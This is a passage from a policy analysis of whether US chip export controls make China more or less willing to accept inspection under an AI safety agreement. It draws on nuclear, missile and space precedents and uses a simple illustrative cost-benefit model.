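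When the threat to trade is weak, suppliers can also pay countries to join, as the Fund did. If a country can replace half of its loss, a payment of 4 restores the tipping point, at six other members. China needed money to convert its refrigerator factories, but it does not need money to develop AI. American limits on American AI might work in place of payment, provided that they took effect only if China accepted limits too. Otherwise China could benefit from American restraint without joining.

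China's decision would also affect whether other countries benefit from joining, because outsiders in the example keep trading with one another. If China stayed out and one day made enough chips to replace half of what the members withheld from other countries, those countries would no longer benefit from joining either. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar danger in 1990, when two countries that made their own CFCs could have supplied every country that refused to join.

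## What happened when technology was denied or offered to rivals before?

The nuclear and ozone treaties each brought in most of the world's countries. The United States has also dealt with the Soviet Union and China separately, withholding technology or offering it. It kept an embargo on the Soviet Union while the two countries signed arms treaties. It offered China reactors, and later satellites, in return for limits on what China sold abroad. Since 2011, Congress has stopped NASA from working directly with China.

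The rival accepted some limits in the first three of these cases. That proportion is weak evidence of how often rivals accept limits, because people remember such episodes partly for the agreements they produced. Including the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, would lower it.

### Arms treaties under an embargo

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. No treaty bound its members, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, describes it as an informal organisation. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and officials checked companies' export applications against them. Officials could still grant exceptions for goods on the lists.

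CoCom's controls loosened during the 1970s. The CIA attributed this partly to the Soviet Union's growing ability to make the restricted goods itself. Many members also wanted to profit from trade during détente, the period of eased tension between the superpowers.

In May 1972, while the controls were loosening, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other limited missile defences. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, instead of sending inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

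The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles and watched their destruction. Each country could station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

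The embargo on the Soviet Union was tighter by then. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its CoCom partners to allow no exceptions for exports of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. In 1981 President Reagan also got them to call their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. Moscow therefore accepted far more inspection under the strict embargo than it had when the embargo was looser.

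This shows that denying a rival technology doesn't always rule out a verified agreement, but not that the embargo helped. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending. The United States had also begun placing missiles in Europe in 1983 that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Under the treaty, Moscow gave up its missiles in return for the removal of the American ones. Washington did not offer to lift the CoCom controls, which lasted until 1994.

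In a 1972 trade agreement, the United States agreed to charge its normal tariffs on Soviet goods. Congress then made this conditional on the Soviet Union letting more people emigrate, and the Soviet government rejected the agreement in January 1975. Arms talks continued anyway and led to a second SALT agreement in 1979.

Moscow mostly complied with its arms control treaties, but not always. It built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. Moscow destroyed its missiles as the INF treaty required. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. INF inspections had ended in 2001.

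The comparison with AI is weaker because CoCom and the arms treaties covered different things. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so inspectors could count them without anyone deciding what it could import. An AI agreement would probably have to count the same kinds of chips that the United States is withholding.

### Reactors in return for export limits

American companies could not sell China a reactor without a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two governments. The governments signed one in July 1985, after four years of talks, and it formally took effect that December. But Congress had attached conditions, and trade under the agreement could not begin until March 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* explains what happened in between.

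The United States wanted IAEA inspections of whatever it supplied to China. The Chinese "adamantly refused to accept that condition", according to the head of the US arms control agency at the time. The two governments agreed instead to exchange information and let American officials visit. A memorandum they drafted in 1987 provided for yearly visits to reactors. If there was a discrepancy, the two governments would "consult".

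Congress approved the agreement in December 1985, but on condition that the president first certify three things:

- The visits and other arrangements would effectively ensure that China used American supplies peacefully.
- China had given further details of its nonproliferation policy, and they were consistent with an American law against nuclear exports to countries that spread nuclear weapons.
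- A clause about considering Chinese requests to reprocess fuel "favorably" did not oblige Washington to agree.

Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. President Clinton later conceded that continuing questions about China's contacts with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme had caused the delay. After the Tiananmen killings in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded a further assurance that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons.

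China began to meet these demands in the mid-1990s. In May 1996 it promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked IAEA safeguards. In September 1997 it issued regulations on nuclear exports, and the next month it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters.

The hardest American demand concerned Iran. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, recounts that China agreed to cancel the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant, finish two minor projects, and start no others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require this, since it allows members to help one another with inspected civilian facilities. Some in China's armed forces and defence industry thought their government was making a concession and getting nothing in return.

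Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998. Medeiros, who interviewed officials on both sides, concluded that China did not agree to restraint mainly to get reactors. President Jiang Zemin was about to make the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader since 1985, and he hoped it would repair relations. China's nuclear industry had already bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia, was having trouble fitting them together, and was scaling back its plans. By the time Medeiros finished his study, China had bought no American reactors.

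The American side was more eager to sell. In 1997 Westinghouse and other US companies lobbied Congress for the right to bid in a Chinese market they thought might be worth $50 billion. Even after Congress's review ended in March 1998, the US Energy Department held up 16 applications to export technology. It wanted one general promise that China would not pass the technology on, but China offered assurances case by case. The governments did not settle that dispute until 2003.

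Westinghouse sold China four reactors in 2007, in a deal announced at $8 billion. It also agreed to transfer the technology so that Chinese companies could eventually build the reactors themselves. China then developed a larger version, which it planned to export. Access to American technology therefore helped China become more self-reliant, an outcome that critics of the chip controls usually blame on denying access.

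### Did China keep its promise on Iran?

Medeiros wrote that the CIA's regular reports had confirmed China's compliance from 1997 to 2001. But Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, notes that the CIA's February 2001 report dropped an earlier remark that China's promise seemed to be holding. In 2003 the agency's director warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the promise.

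The Congressional Research Service reviewed public US intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011 and found no nuclear cooperation with Iran by the Chinese government or Chinese companies. But Shirley Kan, an analyst at the Service, lists reports that Chinese companies supplied Iran with special steel in 2007, and later with valves and gauges useful for enriching uranium. The Chinese government seems to have ended its own nuclear projects in Iran without stopping every Chinese company from selling there.

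### Satellites in return for missile limits

In the 1990s American companies wanted to launch satellites on Chinese rockets because the launches were cheap. Each satellite needed a US export licence, so Washington could deprive China's launch company of business by refusing the licence. US law also required sanctions on foreign companies that sold certain missile technology, and these sanctions could block satellite licences.

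The US government wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines that several Western countries adopted in 1987. The guidelines mainly restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The two governments then had much the same exchange several times.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Imposed sanctions, then waived them | First promised to follow the guidelines, then delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan |
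| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions again, then waived them | Repeated the promise |
| 1998 | Considered offering more satellite launches and support for membership in the regime | Said it was "actively studying" whether to join |
| November 2000 | Waived sanctions and agreed to consider satellite licences again | Promised not to help other countries develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons |
| 2001–02 | Imposed new sanctions, which blocked satellite exports | Published its missile export controls |

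China's promises left room for further sales. In 2000 a Senate committee reported that, according to the State Department, China had accepted the regime's guidelines but not its list of controlled items, so the two governments could disagree about which parts China might still sell. China also treated contracts signed before its November 2000 promise as exempt. Within months of that promise, a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components, according to press reports that Kan cites.

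The US commitment was also limited. In November 2000 the United States agreed to process applications for satellite licences, but not to approve them. No president has issued the waiver needed to export a satellite to China since 1998. US sanctions in September 2001 named one Chinese company but stopped satellite exports to the whole country, because a US law treated all Chinese government work on missiles and space as a single "person".

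Both governments could therefore say that the other had not done its part. The shipments to Pakistan reportedly came before the new sanctions, which supports the American account. But China had little reason to expect a steady supply of satellites even if it had stopped the shipments. Congress still banned satellite exports to China in 2013, when it relaxed the rules for most other countries.

The promises had some effect. According to official US reports and statements cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China*, China significantly curtailed its nuclear and missile transfers in the 1990s. A State Department official later said that China no longer sold complete missile systems of the kind the regime covers. But Chinese companies kept supplying parts and know-how, which helped Pakistan and Iran build their own missiles.

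By 2006 some sanctioned Chinese companies had begun to seek American training in export controls. Kan took this as evidence that sanctions worked, since the sanctions had hurt their business. But in 2011 one of these companies, the arms maker Norinco, and two others tried to sell $200 million of weapons to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite UN sanctions.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. It had passed up membership when Washington was encouraging it to join, and by the time it applied, its companies' sales had given members reason to doubt its export controls. It therefore has no say in the rules that Washington wants it to follow. Some experts thought China would cooperate more if it could help write the rules, but this is untested because China was not admitted.

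### Why the nuclear promises held better

The same two governments negotiated over reactors and missiles in the same decade, so the difference in results is informative. Medeiros attributed the difference mainly to Chinese officials' beliefs. By the 1990s, these officials had come to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, but few thought the same about missiles or regarded the missile guidelines as a genuine international standard.

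Taiwan also mattered more to the talks on missiles. In September 1992 President Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, and many Chinese officials came to see limits on their missile exports as something to trade for limits on American arms sales. The United States refused to link the two. China delivered missiles to Pakistan two months later. Kan thought that China had probably planned the delivery before the aircraft sale was approved, although it looks like retaliation.

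Medeiros concluded that American pressure worked best when it sped up or widened a change that China had already begun. It could sometimes force Beijing to promise changes it resisted, but those promises were less likely to last. Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, a summary of his 2007 book, shows that he still gave American diplomacy a significant role.

Reactors and satellites probably explain only part of China's restraint on exports, because its arms control policy was changing generally. Gill and Medeiros recount in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China also signed treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing in the 1990s, after criticising them for years.

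For AI, this history suggests that an offer of chips would do more to strengthen a commitment Chinese officials already favoured than to win one they opposed. It also suggests that the offer would be less effective if Washington used chip sales to settle other disputes at the same time.

### Exclusion from NASA

Since April 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific approval. The rule is called the Wolf Amendment, after Congressman Frank Wolf, who proposed it. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the activity will not pass sensitive technology to China and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment denies China cooperation without offering to lift the ban if China changes how it behaves in space.

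In 1992, China's leaders approved a programme leading to a space station. China launched its first small space laboratory in September 2011, so the laboratory must have been nearly complete when Congress passed the ban. China finished a permanent station, Tiangong, in late 2022. People often cite Tiangong as proof that exclusion drives China to build its own technology, but these dates do not support that claim.

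Washington had kept China out of the International Space Station before 2011, and this may have strengthened China's resolve to build its own station. But the Soviet Union had built several stations and Russia still became a partner in the international one, so a country can want both its own station and a role in a shared one. Exclusion did not stop China from building a station, but we can't tell from this case whether the ban kept useful technology from the Chinese armed forces, which was one of its purposes.

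The Wolf Amendment's ban now limits American scientists too. China brought rocks back from the Moon in 2020 and in 2025 agreed to lend samples to foreign researchers, including some at two American universities. The American researchers needed special clearance under the amendment just to apply.

Some cooperation on safety has continued. In 2021, NASA and its Chinese counterpart exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. Both sides benefited immediately, and neither had to hand over technology or admit an inspector.

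### Limiting exports and admitting inspectors

China's promises on reactors and missiles mostly concerned what it sold to other countries. Keeping those promises meant losing some customers, but China did not have to show foreigners its own weapons plants. The United States could look for violations from outside China by tracking shipments or studying the buyers' facilities. Even so, the Clinton administration did not formally conclude until 2000 that Pakistan had received complete missiles from China.

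A promise to limit China's own AI development would be harder to check from outside, and China would have more to lose by opening its sites. The INF Treaty is the only one of these cases in which a rival let foreigners inspect its military facilities. The Soviet Union agreed to this because the United States opened its own facilities in return, and the deal did not include American technology.

China has allowed some checks of imported goods on its own territory. In 1985 it accepted only visits and exchanges of information. The renewed nuclear agreement of 2015 went further, according to the Congressional Research Service. If either side doubts that IAEA safeguards are working on what it supplied, the two sides can review the facility's design, exchange accounting records and name people to examine the accounting system. China can reprocess fuel covered by the agreement only at sites under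 IAEA safeguards or eligible for them.

Australia has a similar arrangement for the uranium it sells to China. Its safeguards office reported that all of this material was accounted for in 2013 and that China had used it only for peaceful purposes.

These checks cover foreign material in civilian plants, and China can keep other nuclear sites closed. They are a useful precedent for tracking American chips after a sale to China, but a much weaker one for inspecting a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips, because a foreign supplier would have no claim to the equipment inside.

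## Should denial make China more or less willing to accept verification?

An AI agreement would require China to let foreigners check data centres full of its own chips. China would agree only if it expected to gain more from the agreement than it lost from the inspections. Denial could make China more or less willing to agree, because it makes access to foreign chips more valuable but can also make an American promise of access harder to believe.

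### A rule for accepting inspection

In a simple model, China accepts inspection if:

(*A* × *P*) + *S* > *C*

- *A* is the value to China of the chips or computing services that suppliers promise.
- *P* is the chance, in Beijing's judgement, that they will keep the promise.
- *S* is what China gains in safety, including from knowing that inspectors also check American developers.
- *C* is the cost of inspection, such as lost commercial and military secrets.

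Suppose access is worth 10, the chance of getting it is 0.6, the safety benefit is 2 and the burden of inspection is 7. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. China's expected benefit is 10 × 0.6 + 2 = 8, which is more than 7, so it accepts inspection. The other rows of the table each change one or two of these numbers.

| Case | *A* | *P* | *S* | Total gain | *C* | China's decision |
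|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | accepts |
| Chinese chips replace half the value of access | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 7 | refuses |
| Beijing trusts the promise less | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | refuses |
| Inspection also exposes companies to sanctions | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 9 | refuses |
| Beijing fears AI more, and nobody offers chips | 0 | – | 8 | 8 | 7 | accepts |

Once access is worth only 5, even a completely reliable promise would bring China's gain to 7, which is no more than the cost. But if China is frightened enough, it accepts verification without getting any chips.

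Because the offer's value is *A* × *P*, denial can raise *A* and still weaken the offer if it lowers *P* enough. For example, if tighter controls raise the value of access from 10 to 14 but cut the chance of getting it from 0.6 to 0.4, the offer's value falls from 10 × 0.6 = 6 to 14 × 0.4 = 5.6. Much of the argument about leverage is about the relative size of these two effects.

### Something to trade

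Washington cannot offer China access that China already has. If Chinese companies could buy Blackwells freely, *A* would be zero, and the remaining safety benefit of 2 would be less than the cost of 7. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of leverage", which uses American AI exports to win concessions, and said its supporters included people who promote international safety standards. The strategy competes with two other aims, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguished when the Trump administration was replacing the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials could try to lock in an American monopoly or sell as widely as possible, but neither aim would leave them chips to bargain with.

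Washington could also sell China the chips and threaten to stop, but denial gives it a stronger position during negotiations because chips already sold keep working for years after a cutoff. Without that delay, the threat of losing access would, in theory, be as strong an incentive as the promise of gaining it.

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest case for denial as a route to an agreement. It recommends talks limited to AI safety, without chip sales, alongside "maximum pressure", meaning controls with every loophole closed. McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States and thinks it refuses limits because it still hopes to catch up. He argues that tighter controls could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, which would make Beijing fear American AI and welcome even modest limits on it. He thinks China would then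 comply because it would expect superior American models to catch any cheating.

In terms of the rule, McGuire leaves *A* at zero and relies on fear of American AI to raise *S*. He wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so China's reward for accepting inspection would be limits on American AI rather than chips.

McGuire's own historical example suggests that fear of a shared disaster matters more than being behind. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months. The United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the years without progress, so a large lead had not been enough to produce an agreement. The Soviet Union also spent the rest of the 1960s building missiles until it had nearly caught up. McGuire considers it too dangerous to wait for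 an AI version of the crisis, which is reasonable, but that doesn't change what the example suggests about why the two sides agreed.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also ties good prospects for safety talks to a large American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company argues that in a close race, developers release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Such a lead might well make American developers more careful, but it might also make Chinese developers hurry, since they would be further behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from tighter controls.

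### Buying time

Supporters of the controls need them only to slow Chinese AI, not stop it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the controls were built to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress. The delay could give engineers time to develop ways of checking chips and governments time to agree on limits.

A lead also gives the United States room to be cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If American developers paused for twelve months while Chinese developers kept going at their present speed, the United States would end up four months behind if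 it had started with an eight-month lead, but still six months ahead if it had started with an eighteen-month lead.

The United States cannot use its lead to pause and then use the same lead to win China's agreement to limits. A pause that reduced an eighteen-month lead to six months would leave China closer than it is today, and McGuire thinks today's gap is already too small to make Beijing accept limits. The United States would therefore need China's agreement before pausing. The controls also slow only Chinese developers, so if the first dangerous system is American, they will have provided no extra time to prepare for it unless American developers also slowed down.

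Delay can also use up the bargaining power that denial creates. Suppose the value of access starts at 10 and falls by 1 a year as China's own chips improve, while the other terms stay the same. China's gain then falls from 8 to 7.4 after one year and 6.8 after two, so within two years China would reject an offer it would have accepted at the start.

Access might instead become more valuable over time. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank and one of the best-known advocates of strict controls, told the US Senate that China's best chips were falling further behind America's. That gap matters most for a Chinese company trying to match the best American models, because it limits what the company can build. A military unit that needs a fixed amount of compute for a particular job cares more about how many chips China can produce, and that number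 is growing.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives another reason why access to chips may lose value. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and smaller models are becoming more useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a strong model despite the controls and spent much less than its American competitors. The paper concludes that policymakers should stop treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. Anthropic replies that researchers need compute to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a country with fewer chips will also find fewer of these improvements.

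Both points can be true, because efficient methods make each chip more useful and researchers with more chips can find such methods more easily. Access to more chips would lose most of its value only for uses where China already had enough compute, and training the most capable models probably isn't one of them.

### Does denial speed self-sufficiency?

Critics say the controls give China a reason to replace foreign chips, and each replacement makes a later offer of foreign chips less attractive. Feith answers that China came to dominate or became self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, ships and drones without facing comparable American controls. He argues that looser controls "would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it", because China's industry lacks the tools and know-how that the controls withhold. Anthropic adds that Beijing's main chip programmes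 began years before the AI chip controls.

These examples show that China pursues self-sufficiency even without denial, but denial may still speed it up. Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to choose a slower Huawei chip over an Nvidia chip it could easily buy. Denial gave Huawei customers, whose purchases help pay for better designs and software. Those developers would probably return to Nvidia if they could, but Beijing has restricted even the chips that Washington approved, so lifting the controls would no longer restore their old dependence on Nvidia.

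Feith calls chipmaking equipment possibly the most important part of the controls, because chips provide compute today while the equipment provides the ability to make chips later. This suggests that a negotiator should offer China chips but keep the equipment controls strict. China would get computing power without the means to replace its supplier, so access to the chips would stay valuable for longer. But Beijing might refuse chips that came with permanent dependence on that supplier.

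### Why China might not believe the offer

China's reaction to Amodei's essay shows how denial can discredit a safety proposal. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate a slowdown with China, but he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (KPBS, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

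These statements are weak evidence about what China would accept. They were responses to an essay by a company executive, at a time when no government had offered China a deal. A government that wanted the controls lifted would call them hostile whether or not they affected its willingness to admit inspectors.

Still, the reaction fits a security dilemma, in which one country takes a step it considers defensive and its rival sees it as aggression and responds in kind. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring this danger. Inspection is especially open to suspicion because the inspecting country learns exactly where its rival is weak.

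Chinese scholars have reason to doubt that better relations would make American promises more reliable. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, on Trump and Xi's November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. Zhu called it their "friendliest, most positive" meeting of the year, but said it "will not alter the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China. Someone who thinks this way would give *P* a low value even when the two leaders get along.

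American policy has also changed direction several times. Chatham House calls it "inconsistent and mercurial" and says this makes it hard for America's own partners to plan. China would have more reason to worry, because if the policy changed again after it had opened its data centres, it could not take back what inspectors had learned.

Supporters of denial can reply that the controls have already done all the damage to China's trust in the United States that they will do, so lifting them now would give up the advantage without restoring that trust. This is partly right, since Chinese officials will remember that the supply can be cut off. But some trust can return. Chinese officials would learn more about the next year's supply from a year of reliable deliveries than from another year of refusals, and the United States could limit its risk by keeping those deliveries small.

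### Inspection and sanctions

Denial could also raise *C*, because an honest inventory of China's AI chips would reveal smuggled ones, which may account for about a third of the country's computing power. The records might show which companies bought them and through whom. Feith wants the Commerce Department to add more Chinese companies to the Entity List and wants Congress to pass a law that would help identify those that copy American models. A Chinese company could reasonably fear that American prosecutors would use its declarations to safety inspectors to indict it.

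This argument follows from how the controls work, and no public record shows Chinese officials refusing inspection for this reason. Negotiators could reduce the problem by promising not to punish past purchases. Washington would then have to forgive smuggling it had spent years trying to stop, and American companies that had followed the rules would object.

### Who gains inside China

A deal that gave China chips in exchange for inspections would help some Chinese organisations and hurt others. AI developers would get better hardware, while Huawei would face more competition and the security services would have to admit foreign inspectors. Denial increases Huawei's sales, so it may strengthen a company that has reason to oppose the deal. Feith himself suggests that some people in Beijing may want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells.

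In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby argued that Washington had to choose between treating China as the enemy and recruiting it to help keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. On a visit to China, he had met researchers and company leaders who were seriously debating how to keep AI models in line with human intentions. He came away thinking it was wrong to assume that nobody could talk to China about AI safety. McGuire replied that the two countries could still cooperate on narrow shared dangers "while in fierce competition".

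Pressure might also help the people in Beijing who favour talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and so had an incentive to stay on good terms with Trump. That gives China a reason to talk to Washington, though perhaps not to admit inspectors. Outsiders know little about how China's leaders weigh these interests, so any claim that denial strengthens one group over another is largely a guess.

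### Would Washington give up its advantage?

The leverage argument depends on American leaders eventually trading the advantage they are building, but many of its advocates want to keep that advantage. Feith treats the compute lead as something Congress should preserve. McGuire said on the podcast that keeping "as large of a lead as possible" should be enduring American policy. Amodei likewise wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. None of these aims includes a point at which the lead would be large enough to trade.

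If Beijing notices this, it may put the chance of lasting access at 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, access would then have to be worth more than 25 before China accepted:

(7 − 2) ÷ 0.2 = 25

An agreement could make the promise more believable by specifying in advance what China must do, as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. The United States would still have to join it and stay in it.

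Washington has been willing to trade away some controls. When the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, Fortune (2025) wrote that export controls had become "something like a bargaining chip". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it. The administration also shelved a rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after China threatened to retaliate, according to Feith.

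These episodes suggest that China can get some access without accepting inspection. Suppose that by threatening to withhold rare earths, China would lose 3 and win the same access, worth 10 × 0.6 = 6. It would come out 3 ahead. By accepting inspection, it would gain 8 and lose 7, coming out only 1 ahead, so it would choose the threat. So far, however, such methods have won China older chips and relief from particular rules, while Blackwells remain off limits. To trade chips for inspection, Washington has to offer something that China cannot get by other means at a smaller loss.

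McGuire's plan avoids selling chips, but it would require the United States to limit its own AI when it was furthest ahead, which may be even harder to achieve. In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. With a two-year lead, a president would worry less about being overtaken but might also see less need for a deal. China may therefore refuse limits until the gap is large, by which time the United States may refuse them. Fear of an AI disaster does not depend on who is ahead, so it could bring both governments to an agreement at the same time.

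### Freezing a gap

So far the rule has covered only inspection, but inspectors would presumably be checking compliance with limits on AI development. The form of those limits may matter more than inspection to a country that is behind.

Suppose AI in the United States is at level 100 and AI in China is at level 92, and each gains one level a month, so China is eight months behind. Real AI abilities don't fit on a single scale, but this one shows how different agreements would affect the gap.

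| Agreement | United States after two years | China after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 116 | 8 |
| Both stop now | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Both advance at half speed | 112 | 104 | 8 |
| Both stop at level 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

If both countries stop now, the gap becomes permanent. If both slow to half speed, the gap also remains, and China takes sixteen months instead of eight to reach today's American level. A common ceiling lets China catch up while the United States waits. Both countries can therefore support a "mutual slowdown" while each means an agreement that the other would reject.

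The rule needs another term, *G*, for what China gives up by staying behind:

(*A* × *P*) + *S* > *C* + *G*

In the starting case, China gains only 1 more than it loses from inspection, so it refuses if *G* is 1 or more. Supplying chips could help close the gap and reduce *G*, but supporters of denial want to prevent that.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. McGuire expects China to resist limits. Both could be right, because China would have reason to favour limits that mainly hold back the leader and oppose limits that preserve the leader's position. The think tank also doubts that governments can count and cap AI as they do weapons, since AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories and skilled people. This doubt is a serious objection to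 a ceiling on ability, like the one in the table. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check, but it would raise more directly the question of whether China could have as many as the United States.

A wider gap could make China either more or less willing to accept a freeze. McGuire's argument implies that *G* falls as China loses hope of catching up, because China would no longer give up much by stopping. But a freeze would also lock in a greater disadvantage. If China were twenty-four months behind, stopping both countries would leave it at level 76 instead of 92. A government that expected AI to decide future wars might take almost any risk to avoid being held that far behind.

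An agreement that banned only certain dangerous abilities in AI models would largely avoid the problem. If both countries kept their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, neither would lose much in economic or military competition. McGuire accepts that both have an interest in preventing such help. China would still have to accept some checks, but it could keep trying to catch up.

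### What would distinguish the arguments

Washington could test the leverage argument by offering China a reliable supply of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in return for inspections at named data centres. If China asked for deliveries before the inspections, it would probably be because it doubted the promise of supply. If it accepted the chips but tried to exclude certain sites, the obstacle would be the inspections themselves. A flat refusal while Chinese developers were still short of chips would be strong evidence against the leverage argument.

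McGuire's version would gain support only if the gap widened and Beijing then proposed binding limits on both countries. More secrecy and faster spending on chips would count against it. The case for buying time depends on whether governments use the delay to build and test a workable method of inspection. If China's own chips improve before that method is ready, the controls will have used up leverage without preparing for an agreement.

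A change in China's position on inspection after the controls tightened or loosened would be much more useful evidence for assessing the distrust argument than the tone of a summit. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, yet China's account of the talks still promised more cooperation on AI, which counts against the idea that every new control ends dialogue. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the cooperation under discussion as exchanging testing methods and warning each other of serious incidents, so it did not test whether China would admit inspectors.

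If the self-sufficiency argument is right, Chinese investment and output should have grown faster after each tightening of chip controls than earlier plans would explain. The argument would be stronger if Chinese companies kept choosing domestic chips even when Beijing let them buy better foreign ones. If China accepted inspectors after a serious AI accident, with no change in chip policy, fear would explain its decision better than chip access would. If it still demanded chips after such an accident, that would show that access matters even to a frightened government.

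## What has China said and done about AI safety since the controls began?

China has discussed AI safety with the United States despite the chip controls. In 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. China has also endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It has not accepted any international limit on how it develops AI, or agreed to let foreigners inspect its chips, data centres or models.

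These steps involve very different commitments. A government that only talks commits to nothing. One that exchanges information tells the other side something useful and new, such as that an AI system has got into a hospital's network. A government that accepts a limit promises not to do something it otherwise could, and one that accepts inspection lets others check whether it is complying.

### The record since 2022

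| Date | US controls | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complained to the World Trade Organization |
| Oct–Nov 2023 | Tightened the controls | Signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and agreed to talks with Washington |
| May 2024 | – | Met US officials in Geneva and objected to the restrictions |
| July 2024 | – | Suspended nuclear arms control talks over arms sales to Taiwan |
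| Nov 2024 | – | Agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| Dec 2024 | Added memory chips and more chipmaking tools | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| Jan–Feb 2025 | Issued the three-tier rule | Signed the Paris summit's statement on AI, which the US refused to sign |
| Apr 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Restricted rare-earth exports, in answer to US tariffs |
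| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, then suspended the rule | Widened its rare-earth controls, then suspended them |
| Jan 2026 | Allowed some H200 sales | Held back most imports |
| May 2026 | – | Hosted Trump in Beijing |
| Sept 2026 | – | Agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Nov 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips | Threatened countermeasures, then hosted Trump in Shenzhen |

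### Bletchley and Geneva

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened the controls. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits and provided for no checks, so signing it required little of China.

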